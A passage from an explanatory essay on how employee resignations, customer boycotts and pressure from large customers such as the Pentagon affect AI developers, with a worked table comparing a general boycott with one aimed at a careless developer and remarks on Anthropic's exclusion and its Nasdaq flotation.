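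This is a good reason to organize before resigning. The 2018 Google protest combined a few resignations with thousands of signatures from current employees, so the company had to worry about losing many more people. A wave of resignations could also slow a lab if the people leaving have scarce skills, but a wealthy company may replace them quickly.

### Customers who switch

Selective disapproval can also send customers toward a developer they think is more careful. After OpenAI's Pentagon deal, some people boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to number one in the App Store, according to The Decoder. An app ranking reflects recent downloads, so it doesn't show how many people paid for Claude or stayed with it.

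Disapproval of the whole AI industry could have the opposite effect, because careful companies may attract the customers who worry most. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one have 100 customers each. If AI became disreputable, 30 of the careful developer's customers would stop using it, compared with 10 of the careless developer's. The table compares a general boycott with one aimed only at the careless developer.

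| Kind of disapproval | Careful developer's customers | Careless developer's customers | Careful developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All AI is disreputable, and worried customers leave | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Only the careless developer is disreputable, and its worried customers switch | 110 | 90 | 55% |

The general boycott reduces total use by a fifth, so it could do more good than the selective one if use causes most of the harm. If a single careless developer causes most of the danger, that developer's share and resources matter more. A selective boycott also gives companies a reason to become more careful, provided customers can tell real precautions from advertising.

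Large customers can push AI labs to loosen their safeguards. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and its designation of Anthropic also affected private companies with military contracts. These companies may have to stop using Claude in that work, whatever they think of its safeguards. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

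Investors still backed Anthropic. Its Nasdaq flotation on November 19 raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. The company may have lost its largest military customer for good, but it can afford to keep competing with the companies that replaced it.
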